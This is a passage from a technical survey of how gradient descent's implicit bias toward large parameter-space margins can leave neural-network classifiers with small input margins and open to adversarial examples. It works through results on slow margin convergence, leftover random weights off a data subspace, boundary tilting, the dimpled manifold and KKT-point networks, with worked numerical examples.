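The bound is loose. It never guarantees a loss of more than 2.4% of the margin. For a million steps of size 0.05 it gives x* ≥ 0.012, but the actual value is 0.105 when training starts in the middle of the range (w₁ = 2.85, w₂ = −0.25). According to a corollary, standard random initialisation meets the conditions with constant probability, which works out at about 0.15%.

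The simulation is better evidence that the slowness is common. Smorodinsky and colleagues ran 10,000 trials with a step size of 0.05, zero biases and starting weights drawn from a normal distribution with variance 2 (He initialisation, a standard choice for ReLU networks). The loss became small in 2,368 trials, all of which started with w₁ positive and w₂ negative. A neuron that starts with the wrong sign is inactive on the example it should respond to, so it gets no gradient from that example and never becomes active on it. In every successful trial the two output margins came within 0.001 of each other, usually within a few hundred thousand steps. The numerator then settles at half the difference between the sizes of the two starting weights. This value exceeds 1 about 10% of the time, and the trials matched this prediction. In such a run, w₁ − w₂ must reach at least 100 before the boundary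 is within 0.01 of the best one.

### How much margin slowness costs

Smorodinsky and colleagues call this rate prohibitive, and it is for someone who needs the last 1% of the margin. But a margin of 0.92 out of 1 is not small enough to leave the network open to adversarial examples, whereas the linear classifier on the points (11, 1) and (9, 1) keeps a margin of only 0.196 however long it trains. In the simulation, the shortfall is usually smaller. A successful run with the median numerator, about 0.38, has a margin of about 0.97 after a million steps.

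No successful run that starts with zero biases can have a margin below 2/3. To see this, let w₁ start at p and w₂ at −r, with p ≥ r, and let d = b₂ − b₁.

1. Each weight changes by as much as its bias, so the output margins are p + 2b₁ and r + 2b₂.
2. The example that starts with the larger output margin keeps it, so r + 2b₂ ≤ p + 2b₁, which gives d ≤ ½(p − r) ≤ ½p.
3. The denominator is w₁ − w₂ = p + r + b₁ + b₂. Since b₁ is never negative, this is at least p + d, and so at least 3d.

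Hence x* = d/(w₁ − w₂) is at most 1/3. If r is the larger, the same argument applies with the two sides swapped.

Slow training alone can't explain a much smaller margin. Another possible cause is large, badly placed starting weights. If training starts with w₁ = 20, b₁ = −19, w₂ = −1 and b₂ = 0, the loss is 0.37 and the network classifies both examples correctly, but its output reaches zero only 0.05 away from the example +1. Training corrects this so slowly that the margin is still only 0.38 after a million steps of size 0.05.

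Smorodinsky and colleagues argue that larger networks are unlikely to converge faster, because the same dynamics can arise in part of a larger network. This conjecture is plausible, but it concerns the rate of convergence, not how much margin is missing.

### The first steps and when to stop

Real training stops long before logarithms become large, so its early phase matters more than the limit. Bao (2026) simulated linear classifiers in *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics* and found that the weights turn most of the way towards the maximum-margin direction early on, while their length is still growing slowly.

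Bao also proves that, in this phase, the cosine of the angle between the weights and the maximum-margin direction rises roughly as ln ln t, up to a threshold that depends on the data. If the inputs have length at most 1 and the best margin is γ, the threshold is at least γ, and about √γ for favourable data. For γ = 0.1, even the favourable threshold is only 0.32, an angle of about 72°, which does not guarantee that the classifier labels the training set correctly. The constants are also so large that, for the same γ, the proof's upper bound on the number of steps needed to raise the cosine by 0.1 has more than 10⁸⁶ digits. The theorem therefore describes at most the shape of the curve, and the evidence that early turning is fast in practice comes from the simulations.

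A common rule is to stop training when the loss on held-out validation data starts to rise. This rule can end training while the classifier is still improving. In the CIFAR-10 experiment of Soudry and colleagues, the validation loss rose from 0.52 after 50 passes through the data to 1.18 after 4,000, while the validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. The loss on each misclassified image grows with the weights, so the validation loss can rise even when fewer images are misclassified. Soudry and colleagues therefore recommend watching the validation error rather than the loss.

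Stopping training early can help when labels are noisy. In *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) study linear classifiers with more dimensions than training examples, where the true label is partly random. Gradient descent can then fit every training label, including the wrong ones. They prove that with a well-chosen stopping time, the classifier's probabilities approach the true ones as the data grow, but if training never stops, the loss on new data goes to infinity. For a class of these problems, any classifier that fits all the training labels needs exponentially many examples to come close to the lowest possible error, while early stopping needs only polynomially many.

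The stopping time in these theorems depends on the true weights, which nobody knows in practice. The theorems also concern accuracy and probabilities, not input margins. They do show that training long enough to approach the maximum-margin classifier is not always worthwhile. Wu and colleagues also prove that stopping after t steps resembles adding a penalty on the squared length of the weights, with strength 1/(ηt). The two resulting weight vectors differ in direction by at most 45°, and the ratio of their lengths is between 0.585 and 3.415.

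Early stopping is a poor choice in the two-neuron run. Stopping after 500 steps, when the loss is 0.03, gives almost exactly the worst margin of the run.

### Faster methods

The margin improves slowly because the gradient vanishes as the loss falls, so the obvious fix is to take larger steps to compensate. Normalised gradient descent does this by dividing each gradient by the current loss or by the gradient's length. For linear classifiers with the exponential loss, Nacson and colleagues prove that the margin gap then shrinks at least as fast as ln t/√t, and Ji and Telgarsky later improved this rate to 1/t. In *Fast Margin Maximization via Dual Acceleration*, Ji, Srebro and Telgarsky (2021) add a form of momentum, which reuses earlier gradients, and reach 1/t² up to logarithmic factors.

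In the two-neuron run, dividing each gradient by the loss makes the sum of the two output margins grow by exactly 2η per step. The boundary comes within 0.01 of the best position after about 1,940 steps, compared with 10⁴⁴ for plain gradient descent. Smorodinsky and colleagues warn that the large steps this produces can overshoot in nonlinear networks and switch neurons off for good. That does not happen in this run because the neurons are specialised from the start. However, Smorodinsky and colleagues' theorem gives no guarantee for accelerated methods, and it is unclear whether these methods always share the implicit bias of gradient descent.

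Wang and colleagues go further with progressive norm rescaling. Under normalised gradient descent, the part of w perpendicular to the maximum-margin direction settles near a fixed size, where the pulls of the nearest examples balance. After that, the tilt shrinks only because w gets longer. Their method occasionally multiplies w by a number greater than 1. This doesn't move the boundary, but it makes the perpendicular part larger than its balanced size. The next few steps shrink that part again, while w keeps most of its new length. Each cycle reduces the tilt by a roughly constant factor, so the margin gap shrinks exponentially in the number of steps.

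The proof assumes that the nearest training points span the whole data set. This assumption fails on a set of 300 small images of handwritten digits, but the method still increased the margin faster than plain and normalised gradient descent there. It also improved the test accuracy of VGG-16, a deep image network, on CIFAR-10, though Wang and colleagues did not test that network's robustness.

### Training on perturbed examples

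At each step, adversarial training replaces every training example with its worst perturbed version within a radius c. For a linear classifier and Euclidean distance, the worst perturbation lowers every output margin by c‖w‖. If w points in the best direction, the output margins of the perturbed examples are at least (γ − c)‖w‖ instead of γ‖w‖, where γ is the best margin. Reaching the same loss then takes a longer w, whose length grows roughly as ln t/(γ − c). With c at 95% of γ, w becomes about 20 times as long as in ordinary training, and the tilt of the boundary is correspondingly smaller. But with a fixed radius, the tilt still shrinks only as 1/ln t.

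To get a faster rate, Li, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, fix the number of steps T in advance and set the radius c so that its gap from the best margin, γ − c, is proportional to √(ln T/T). One minus the cosine of the angle between the weights and the maximum-margin direction then falls as 1/√T, up to logarithmic factors. Choosing c this way requires knowing γ almost exactly. If c exceeds γ, no linear classifier without a bias can label all the perturbed examples correctly, and the weights converge to a finite solution.

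The classifier can become robust before its direction converges. Once it labels every perturbed training example correctly, every input margin is at least c. Li and colleagues' bound on the loss implies that, with a fixed step size, this takes a number of steps roughly proportional to n/(γ − c)² for n examples, again up to logarithmic factors. Training can therefore reach half the best margin in a practical number of steps.

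When the radius limits the change to each coordinate separately, as is common in attacks on images, training converges to a different boundary, the one with the widest Euclidean margin around all the permitted perturbed examples. Li and colleagues could prove only a logarithmic rate for this case, with step sizes that are exponentially small in the dimension. Feng and Paudice (2026) remove that restriction in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*. They prove that, for any constant step size, the error in direction shrinks at least as fast as ln ln t/ln t, and they give a data set of two points on which it shrinks no faster.

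Large steps make the loss fall faster in ordinary logistic regression, but Feng and Paudice show that this advantage can disappear in adversarial training. The loss still tends to zero on any data set that remains separable under the perturbations. But for every perturbation radius and every number of steps, there is a data set on which the loss after that many steps is still above a constant that depends only on the radius. On the same data set, the loss also increases infinitely often.

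## Data on a flat subspace and the weights that training leaves alone

The linear classifier trained on the points (11, 1) and (9, 1) had a small margin because both points have the same nonzero second coordinate, which doesn't help distinguish them. If the data lies in a subspace through the origin, its coordinates in directions perpendicular to that subspace are all zero, so training doesn't change the weights in those directions. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) proves that the random initial values that remain in those directions can make a network vulnerable to adversarial examples.

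### Weights without a gradient

Their network has m hidden ReLU neurons and no biases:

N(x) = Σ uᵢ max(0, wᵢ·x).

The input x has d coordinates. Each coordinate of each wᵢ starts as a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/d, and each output weight uᵢ is 1/√m or −1/√m at random. Gradient descent on the logistic loss changes the wᵢ but not the uᵢ. The training data lie in a linear subspace P of dimension d − ℓ, where ℓ is the number of dimensions orthogonal to P.

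A step of size η changes the weights of neuron i by

ηuᵢ Σ pⱼyⱼxⱼ,

where the sum runs over the training examples on which the neuron is active, yⱼ is the label of example j, and pⱼ is the probability that the network currently gives to the wrong label. Every xⱼ lies in P, so the change lies in P too. The part of wᵢ at right angles to P, written ŵᵢ, therefore keeps its random starting value however long training lasts.

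These leftover weights have no effect on inputs in P, but they matter as soon as an input leaves P. Theorem 4.1 concerns the gradient of the output at any point x₀ in P, whether or not x₀ is a training example. If k neurons are active on x₀, then with probability at least 1 − exp(−ℓ/16) over the random start,

length of the off-subspace part of the gradient ≥ √(kℓ / 2md).

To prove this, Melamed and colleagues write the off-subspace part of the gradient as the sum of uᵢŵᵢ over the k active neurons. Only the weights inside P determine which neurons are active, and the ŵᵢ never influence those weights. The k terms are therefore independent random vectors, and each of the sum's ℓ coordinates is normal with variance k/(md). The sum's squared length is close to kℓ/(md) and is very rarely less than half that.

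CIFAR-10 images have d = 3,072 input values. Melamed and colleagues applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most, and found that 216 directions account for 95% of the variance. Treating the images as exactly flat in the remaining directions gives ℓ = 2,856. If half the neurons are active, the gradient's norm is at least √(0.5 × 0.93 / 2) ≈ 0.48, and typically 0.68. For an output of 5, the first-order distance to the boundary is then at most about 10, and typically about 7. By comparison, an input whose coordinates are all about 1 in size has length 55. Along a random off-subspace direction, however, the same estimate gives a distance to the boundary of about 390.

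A perturbation of 7 to 10 is 13% to 19% of the input's length, far more than the 0.2% that fooled GoogLeNet. The percentage falls as 1/√d if the other proportions stay the same, but for a photograph with 150,528 input values it is still about 2% to 3%. The theorem identifies a real weakness, but in a two-layer network of this kind it is much milder than the one people have measured in deep networks.

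Longer training moves the boundary away from the data only slowly. The off-subspace gradient stays about the same, so the distance to the boundary grows in proportion to the output. Because the output grows logarithmically, as described above, reaching an output of 10 takes about 150 times as many steps as reaching 5.

A linear classifier that starts from random weights has the same problem, but starting from zero avoids it. This doesn't work for a ReLU network, because neurons with zero weights are inactive on every input and get no gradient.

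### One perturbation for many inputs

A large gradient alone does not guarantee that an adversarial example exists. Theorem 5.1 closes this gap for narrow networks. Suppose the output at x₀ is positive, and consider the perturbation

z = α (Σ ŵᵢ over neurons with negative uᵢ − Σ ŵᵢ over neurons with positive uᵢ).

The number α sets the length of z. For a neuron with negative uᵢ, the product wᵢ·z contains α‖ŵᵢ‖², which is about αℓ/d, plus cross terms with the other neurons, which add up to about α√(ℓm)/d. If ℓ is much larger than m, the first term dominates, so adding z raises the weighted sum of every neuron that pushes the output down. By the same argument, it lowers the weighted sum of every neuron that pushes the output up.

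The proof counts only the neurons with negative uᵢ that are already active on x₀. If there are k₋ of them, choosing α = 8√m·d·N(x₀)/(ℓk₋) makes the output fall by at least 2N(x₀), which flips its sign. The length of z is at most

8√2 · N(x₀) · (m/k₋) · √(d/ℓ).

For a negative output, −z works the same way. The direction does not depend on x₀, so up to sign and length it is a universal perturbation for the whole subspace. This direction differs from the gradient, which involves only the active neurons. Melamed and colleagues avoided the gradient direction because they could not rule out that moving along it would switch on neurons that push the output back.

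The theorem requires ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1) ln(m²d), which allows at most 8 neurons in the CIFAR-10 example. With an output of 5 and a quarter of the neurons in k₋, the bound on the length of z is about 235, more than four times the length of the input. The result is mainly useful for very large d, because the input's length grows as √d while the bound stays the same. With the example's proportions, the bound is smaller than the input's length only when d exceeds about 55,000.

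The true distance is probably much shorter. An independent calculation shows that the slope of the output along the universal direction is typically about (k/m)√(ℓ/d), or 0.48 here, regardless of the network's width. This gives a first-order distance of about 10, not much more than the 7 along the gradient. Melamed and colleagues attribute the limit on width to their proof technique.

### Smaller starting weights and weight decay

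The leftover weights come from the random initialization, so using smaller starting weights makes them smaller. Dividing all the starting weights by 10 divides the off-subspace gradient by 10. Melamed and colleagues recommend initializing with a standard deviation of 1/(d√2) instead of 1/√d, and prove that the off-subspace gradient is then at most 1/√d with high probability.

Weight decay, which adds ½λ‖w‖² to the loss, also works because it multiplies the leftover weights by 1 − ηλ at every step, and the gradient of the original loss doesn't change them. The table below applies these formulas to the CIFAR-10 example with an output of 5.

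| Training | Typical off-subspace gradient | First-order distance |
|---|---|---|
| Standard start, no weight decay | 0.68 | 7 |
| Starting weights divided by 10 | 0.068 | 73 |
| Starting standard deviation 1/(d√2) | 0.0087 | 575 |
| λ = 0.0005, 20,000 steps of size 0.1 | 0.25 | 20 |
| λ = 0.0005, 100,000 steps of size 0.1 | 0.0046 | 1,090 |

In the last row, the leftover weights have shrunk to about 0.7% of their starting size, and the distance is about 20 times the length of the input. The settings in that row are ordinary for an image classifier, although the step size usually falls during training. The amount of shrinkage depends on the sum of all the step sizes, so a short run with small steps leaves the weights almost unchanged. After 10,000 steps of size 0.001, for example, they keep 99.5% of their size. But many fragile networks were trained for a long time with weight decay, and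 leftover starting weights alone can't explain their fragility.

Melamed and colleagues also ran experiments that go beyond the theorem's assumptions. They trained small networks on 7 points on a line in the plane and on 25 points on a plane in three dimensions. With the usual starting weights, the decision boundary passed close to the points in the off-subspace direction. Using smaller starting weights or weight decay moved it much farther away.

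They also trained three-layer networks on MNIST images of handwritten digits, after projecting the images onto their 32 leading PCA directions so that they lay exactly in a subspace. They measured robustness with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly steps along the gradient and returns to the permitted region. Smaller starting weights in the first layer increased the perturbation that the attack needed, both off the subspace and when it could move in any direction. The smaller weights had almost no effect on attacks confined to the subspace, so any vulnerability there needs another explanation and remedy.

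### Random and barely trained networks

The argument about leftover weights extends an older one about networks with entirely random weights, which *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Ullah and colleagues, 2022) summarises. In 2020, Daniely and Shacham proved that several gradient steps find small adversarial perturbations in random ReLU networks whose layers narrow quickly. In 2021, Bubeck and colleagues showed that one step is enough in wide two-layer networks, and Bartlett and colleagues extended this to deeper ones. One step is enough in the two-layer case because, if the input has length 1 and the weights have variance 1, the output is typically about 1 in size but its gradient has a length of order √d, so a step of order 1/√d can change the output's sign.

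A very wide network can fit its training data while each neuron's weights stay close to their random starting values, which theorists call lazy training. Wang and colleagues define it as a change of at most C/√m in each neuron's weight vector, where C is a constant. They prove that, with high probability over the random start, a single gradient step of order 1/√d on a given input flips the prediction of every network in this range. This holds for any training method, so even adversarial training fails if it keeps the weights within the range.

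The proof first shows that such small changes alter the output by at most a constant. Next, it shows that only about √m of the m neurons can switch between active and inactive, so the gradient's length stays of order √d. Finally, the gradient hardly changes over a step of order 1/√d, so the linear estimate holds up to the boundary.

The width must lie between about d^2.4 and exp(d^0.24), up to unspecified constants. If those constants are all 1, no width satisfies both bounds until d reaches about 3 million, so the experiments are more informative for inputs of ordinary size. Wang and colleagues trained networks with 1,000 to 100,000 neurons to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. They stopped training before any neuron left the lazy range and still got test errors below 1%. The size of the smallest perturbation that flipped the prediction, relative to the length of the input, fell roughly as 1/√d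 as the image size increased from 25 to 784 pixels.

An experiment by Wang and colleagues shows that this conclusion can fail soon after the weights leave the lazy range. They used adversarial training on full-size images scaled to length 1, limited how far each neuron's weights could move, and attacked the networks with perturbations of length 0.2. When the limit was well below 25/√m, where m is the number of neurons, accuracy under attack fell to zero. When it was slightly above 25/√m, the networks resisted the PGD attacks completely. For 1,000 neurons, 25/√m is 0.79 and each weight vector starts with a length of about 28, so a change of less than 3% in each neuron's weights was enough to make robustness possible.

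The lazy results show that good accuracy does not require robustness, but they don't cover training that moves the weights further, as it usually does. Melamed and colleagues cover part of this case. In their setting, the weights inside P can move any distance, and the random-network argument still applies to the weights outside it.

### Tilting along directions of low variance

Real images vary at least slightly in nearly all directions. In the CIFAR-10 example, the other 2,856 directions contain 5% of the variance, so the weights along them do get a gradient. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) describes how a linear classifier's boundary can tilt steeply along a direction in which the data hardly vary, with almost no effect on accuracy.

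For normally distributed data with variance v in one direction and V in another, they derive a formula for the share of inputs that change label when the boundary tilts from angle θ₁ to angle θ₂:

share = (1/π) [arctan(√(v/V) tan θ₂) − arctan(√(v/V) tan θ₁)].

With V = 1 and v = one millionth, tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changes only 0.2% of the labels. The same tilt cuts the distance from a typical point to the boundary by 84%, because that distance is roughly proportional to the cosine of the angle. A tilt that cut the distance by 99% would change about 3% of the labels. Accuracy therefore limits the tilt when v is above zero, but when v is zero, any tilt short of a right angle leaves every label unchanged.

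Tanay and Griffin argue that training can produce a tilted boundary by overfitting. In one of their experiments, images of 100 by 100 pixels have random noise in the left half, and the right half is black for one class and white for the other. They replaced 5% of the images with pure noise, which no classifier can label better than chance. A support vector machine that was allowed to misclassify some training examples did not fit these noisy images, and its weights pointed within 3° of the line joining the two class averages. The weights of a hard-margin machine, which must classify every training example correctly, deviated from that line by 87°, and a barely visible perturbation was enough to make the machine misclassify an image.

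Gradient descent on separable data converges to the same boundary as the hard-margin support vector machine, which has the widest possible margin. This gives no protection here because the noisy images make even the widest margin tiny, and fitting them brings the boundary close to all the ordinary images as well.

The same thing happened with handwritten 3s and 7s. As Tanay and Griffin weakened the penalty on the weights, the angle between the weight vector and the line joining the class averages rose from 4° to 83°. The test error was lowest at a middle setting. With a weaker penalty, the training error approached zero, the test error rose, and directions of low variance came to dominate the weights. However, the weights never tilted along directions with no variance, because those directions cannot help fit the data. A support vector machine uses the shortest weight vector that achieves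 a given fit, so it lacks the untrained weights that Melamed and colleagues study.

A penalty on the weights helps only if it corresponds to distance in the original pixel space. Tanay and Griffin also tried whitening, which rescales the data to have the same variance in every PCA direction, before training a penalised classifier. Its test error was only 1.5%, but a perturbation of length about 10⁻¹⁸ changed its predictions. Rounding errors had left a tiny variance in directions that should have had none, and whitening magnified it enormously.

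### Slow learning along the same directions

Haldar, Xing and Song, in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, attribute imperceptible attacks to the gap between the dimension of the data and that of the input space. Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*, extend the idea to directions in which the data vary little. They attribute the vulnerability to too little training along these directions, whereas Tanay and Griffin attribute it to overfitting. They illustrate this with a classifier that tells birds from insects. Wing length varies widely and separates most of the animals, but some insects have longer wings than the smallest birds. Only the presence of a beak, which varies little, separates the rest.

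Gradient descent uses one step size for all directions, and the sharpest curvature of the loss limits how large it can be. The loss curves more sharply in directions where the data vary more. Suppose the curvature is 100 along one direction and 1 along the other. A step size of 1/100 removes the error along the first direction in one step, but reduces the error along the second by only 1% per step, so halving it takes 69 steps. Problems whose curvature differs this much between directions are called ill-conditioned. For logistic regression and a two-layer linear network, Haldar and colleagues conclude that the number of steps needed along the low-variance direction grows as (σ∥/σ⊥)², where σ∥ and σ⊥ are the within-class standard deviations in the high-variance and low-variance directions.

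That formula leaves out the gap between the classes. Haldar and colleagues say that the time becomes infinite when σ⊥ is zero. But a feature that is always +1 for birds and −1 for insects has no variance within either class, and its weight still gets a useful gradient from every example. Learning is slow only if the gap between the classes is also small. In that case, a bird and an insect with equal wings lie close together, and no classifier can give both a large margin.

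Further training can even reduce some margins, as a four-point example shows. Let the positive examples be (10, 1) and (−2, 1) and the negative ones (−10, −1) and (2, −1), and use a linear classifier without a bias. Under gradient flow from zero weights, the classifier first relies on the first coordinate, and its weights later pass through the direction (0.3, 1). At that point, the margins are 3.8 for the two outer points and 0.38 for the two inner ones, so attacks of length 0.5 and 2 both succeed on half the examples. In the limit, the weights point along (0, 1) and all four margins are 1, so an attack of length 0.5 succeeds on none of the examples and an attack of length 2 succeeds on all of them.

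Haldar and colleagues found that long training made networks much more accurate under attack. They trained convolutional networks on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, for 1,000 passes through the data. After about 10 passes, the training loss was close to zero and the test accuracy barely changed, but the accuracy under PGD attack kept rising. It rose faster with a second-order method, which adapts the step size to the curvature in each direction. It reached about 80% on MNIST when the attack could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas an earlier study had reported 3.5% for ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, 4,000 passes with a first-order method gave about 60% accuracy under attack for changes of up to 8/255, compared with 47% in another earlier study that used adversarial training.

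These figures are surprisingly high, and PGD may overstate the robustness of such networks. The attack follows the gradient of the loss, which becomes exactly zero in 32-bit arithmetic once the right class's score leads by about 100. Long training increases that lead, so the attack can fail even when the boundary is close. An attack on the difference between the class scores would avoid the problem. *Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence* (Haldar, Xing and colleagues, 2026), the journal version, keeps the conclusion that long training and second-order methods improve robustness.

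Second-order methods may also change the boundary that a classifier converges to. Multiplying every gradient by a fixed matrix M is equivalent to running plain gradient descent on inputs multiplied by the square root of M. On separable data, a linear classifier then converges to the boundary with the widest margin in the rescaled space. If M is the inverse of the data's covariance matrix, this rescaling is whitening, which led to the tiny margins in Tanay and Griffin's experiment. The matrices in practical second-order methods change during training, so this argument suggests, but doesn't prove, that these methods can also lead to small margins.

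The gains disappeared when Haldar and colleagues added batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network using their mean and variance over the current batch of examples. They attribute this to a different implicit bias, towards giving all examples the same margin. Since batch normalisation is common in image classifiers, slow convergence may not explain why those networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples.

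### The dimpled manifold

Unlike data on a flat subspace, natural images lie on or near a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) proposes that training first pulls the decision boundary close to the whole image manifold, then bends it slightly to one side or the other of each group of training examples. These bends can be shallow dimples if the classifier's output changes steeply at right angles to the manifold. That steepness also means that every image has an adversarial example close by, just off the manifold.

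They could watch both phases directly in two-layer networks trained on points on a line and on a plane. For CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50, a deep image network, they measured the average distance from test images to the boundary. This distance fell quickly in the first few passes through the data, then fluctuated without falling further or showing the steady gains that Haldar and colleagues report for long training. But standard ResNet-50 uses batch normalisation, so the two results may not conflict.

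In the dimpled manifold model of Shamir and colleagues, the network develops the steep slope during training, whereas in the theorem of Melamed and colleagues, the slope comes from the random initialization because the first layer's off-subspace weights never change. Which explanation applies can depend on the position of the data. Shamir and colleagues illustrate their model with a plane at height 0.5 in a cube. Every example on that plane produces a gradient for the weights on the height coordinate, which acts like the constant input that supplies a bias. If the plane passed through the origin, those weights would get no gradient.

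To test the model on real images, Shamir and colleagues approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it. They split adversarial perturbations into a part along the approximate manifold and a part perpendicular to it. In their examples, the perpendicular part looked like noise and was almost enough to change the label by itself. The part along the manifold was small and barely affected the output, but it showed recognisable features of the target class, such as blue water when the attack aimed to turn a plane into a ship. Attacks confined to the manifold needed much larger perturbations than perpendicular attacks.

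This evidence depends on how well the autoencoder captures the real manifold. Shamir and colleagues also do not explain why the same perturbation often fools networks with different designs and training data. A shared manifold would explain why the boundaries of different networks lie close to the same images, but not why the same perturbation crosses them.

The main published challenge to such explanations is that adversarial examples also exist on the manifold. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) therefore calls the off-manifold assumption questionable, and notes that only one earlier study had supported it with experiments. In *Supplementary Material for Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) partly reconcile the two views by reporting that ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold while others stay on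 it. They also report that robustness to examples on the manifold is essentially the same as accuracy on new data. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) examines how much of the poor performance under attack comes from these examples.

The off-manifold accounts all imply that adversarial training should help, but for different reasons. Shamir and colleagues expect it to deepen the dimples in the decision boundary. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that it removes the boundary's tilt along low-variance directions, and reports that adversarial examples for adversarially trained networks lie closer to the image manifold. Haldar and colleagues point out that perturbed examples vary more in those directions, which speeds up learning there. When the data lie exactly on a subspace, the perturbed examples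 leave it, so the weights that standard training leaves unchanged receive a gradient.

If the data lie in a subspace, a simpler remedy is to project every input onto it before classification, which makes off-subspace perturbations harmless. But Haldar and colleagues cite two studies in which reducing dimension with PCA did not bring the expected robustness. A real image classifier must therefore also have small margins in directions along which its data vary.

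## Nearly orthogonal examples: a large margin in weights, a small one in inputs

*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* studies two-layer ReLU networks trained on nearly orthogonal examples. Vardi and colleagues prove that gradient flow leads to networks with small input margins, even though a network with large ones exists. The cause is gradient flow's bias towards a large margin in parameter space. They build the adversarial perturbations from the training examples, so projecting inputs onto the subspace of the training data would not stop these perturbations.

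### Two networks for the same data

Their introductory example has d inputs in d dimensions, where d is even. Input i is √d·eᵢ, so coordinate i is √d and the others are zero. The first half of the inputs have label +1 and the rest have label −1. With d = 10,000, each input has length 100, and any two inputs are about 141 apart.

Two networks can label these inputs, each with one hidden neuron per example:

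f(x) = Σ vⱼ max(0, wⱼ·x + bⱼ).

In both networks, the output weight vⱼ is the label of example j, and wⱼ points along xⱼ. The first network has wⱼ = 2xⱼ/d and bⱼ = −1. Neuron j therefore has a weight of 0.02 on coordinate j, and its weighted sum is 0.02 × 100 − 1 = 1 on example j and −1 on every other example. A perturbation of length r changes each sum by at most 0.02r. If r is below 50, the example's own neuron stays active and the other 9,999 stay inactive, so the predicted label can't change.

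The second network has wⱼ = xⱼ/d and no biases. The weighted sum of neuron j is 0.01 × 100 = 1 on its own example and exactly 0 on all the others. The network's outputs on the training set are the same as before, but on each example every other neuron is exactly at the threshold where it switches on. We can perturb a positive example by adding 0.04 to each of the 5,000 coordinates that belong to negative examples.

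- The perturbation has length 0.04 × √5,000 = 2√2, or about 2.83.
- Each of the 5,000 negative neurons now outputs 0.01 × 0.04 = 0.0004, which makes 2 in total.
- The network's output falls from 1 to 1 − 2 = −1.

Half of this perturbation is enough to reach the boundary. In the first network, the same change moves the negative neurons from −1 to −0.9992, and the output stays at 1.

| | Negative biases | Zero biases |
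|---|---|---|
| Output margin of every example | 1 | 1 |
| Squared length per neuron (wⱼ, bⱼ, vⱼ) | 0.0004 + 1 + 1 | 0.0001 + 0 + 1 |
| Squared length of all weights | 20,004 | 10,001 |
| Parameter-space margin | 0.00005 | 0.0001 |
| Input margin | 50 | 1.41 |

Here the parameter-space margin is 1 divided by the squared length of the weight vector, because the output grows with the square of that length. The fragile network's margin is twice the first network's, and rescaling the fragile network widens the gap. Multiplying its first-layer weights by 10 and dividing its output weights by 10 leaves the function unchanged but cuts the squared length to 200. No such rescaling shortens the first network's weight vector. The first network's biases protect it against small input perturbations, but they also make its weight vector long, and the parameter-space margin doesn't measure that protection.

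### A robust network exists, but it is not a KKT point

Theorem 3.1 generalises the first network. Suppose that all m examples have length √d and that no two have an inner product larger than ρd in absolute value, for some constant ρ below 1. Then some network with at least m neurons gives every example an output margin of at least 1, and changing the predicted label of any example takes a perturbation longer than (1 − ρ)√d/4.

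The construction uses wⱼ = 2xⱼ/(d(1 − ρ)) and bⱼ = −(1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ). Each neuron's weighted sum, including the bias, is then 1 on its own example and at most −1 on the others. A perturbation of length (1 − ρ)√d/4 changes this sum by at most ½, so no neuron switches on or off. The condition on the inner products is mild. For ρ = ½ and large d, inputs drawn at random from the sphere of radius √d meet it with high probability, even if their number grows as a fixed power of d.

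Theorem 4.1 concerns the networks that training finds. Let p be the largest inner product, in size, between two different examples, and let each class make up at least a share c of the data. The theorem requires

m ≤ (d + 1) / (3(p + 1)).

Then for every two-layer ReLU network at a KKT point of the parameter-space margin problem, a perturbation

z = η Σ yᵢxᵢ, with η > 0 and length of order √(d/(c²m)),

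makes the output at most −1 when subtracted from any positive example, and at least +1 when added to any negative one. By the theorem of Lyu and Li and of Ji and Telgarsky, the limiting direction of gradient flow is such a point, so the limit of training is fragile too.

If p stays bounded and m is proportional to d, the perturbation has bounded length while the inputs have length √d. For random inputs, p is of order √d log d, so the theorem covers about √d/log d examples. The perturbation then has length of order d^¼, up to a logarithmic factor.

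A concrete example has d = 10,000 as before but only 2,500 of the orthogonal inputs, half with each label, because the theorem allows at most 3,333. One KKT point has just two neurons. Up to scale, the positive neuron's weights are the sum of the positive examples minus one ninth of the sum of the negative ones, and its bias is 1,250 − 1,250/9 = 1,111. Its weighted sum is 10,000 + 1,111 = 11,111 on a positive example and −1,111 + 1,111 = 0 on a negative one. The negative neuron is the same with the labels swapped. Subtracting Σ yᵢxᵢ/2,500, a vector of length 2, from a positive example lowers the positive neuron's sum to 5,556 and raises the negative neuron's from 0 to 5,556, so the output is zero.

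No shorter perturbation works, so the input margin is 2, compared with 50 for the network with one neuron per example. After scaling to output margins of 1, the squared length of the weights is 1.34 for the two-neuron network and 5,001 for the robust one. In general, this kind of KKT point has an input margin of √(d/m). Increasing the constant coordinate, which fixed the linear classifier in the two-point example, doesn't help here because the margin doesn't depend on the constant.

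The theorem's constant is much looser. For these 2,500 examples, the last line of the proof guarantees a perturbation of length at most 102, which is longer than the input, although an earlier line gives a sharper bound of 9.5. For random inputs, even the sharper bound is shorter than the input only when d reaches roughly 300,000. So for data of ordinary size, the theorem explains the mechanism, but the evidence for small margins has to come from experiments.

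### The proof in three steps

At a KKT point, the weights of each neuron are a combination of training examples:

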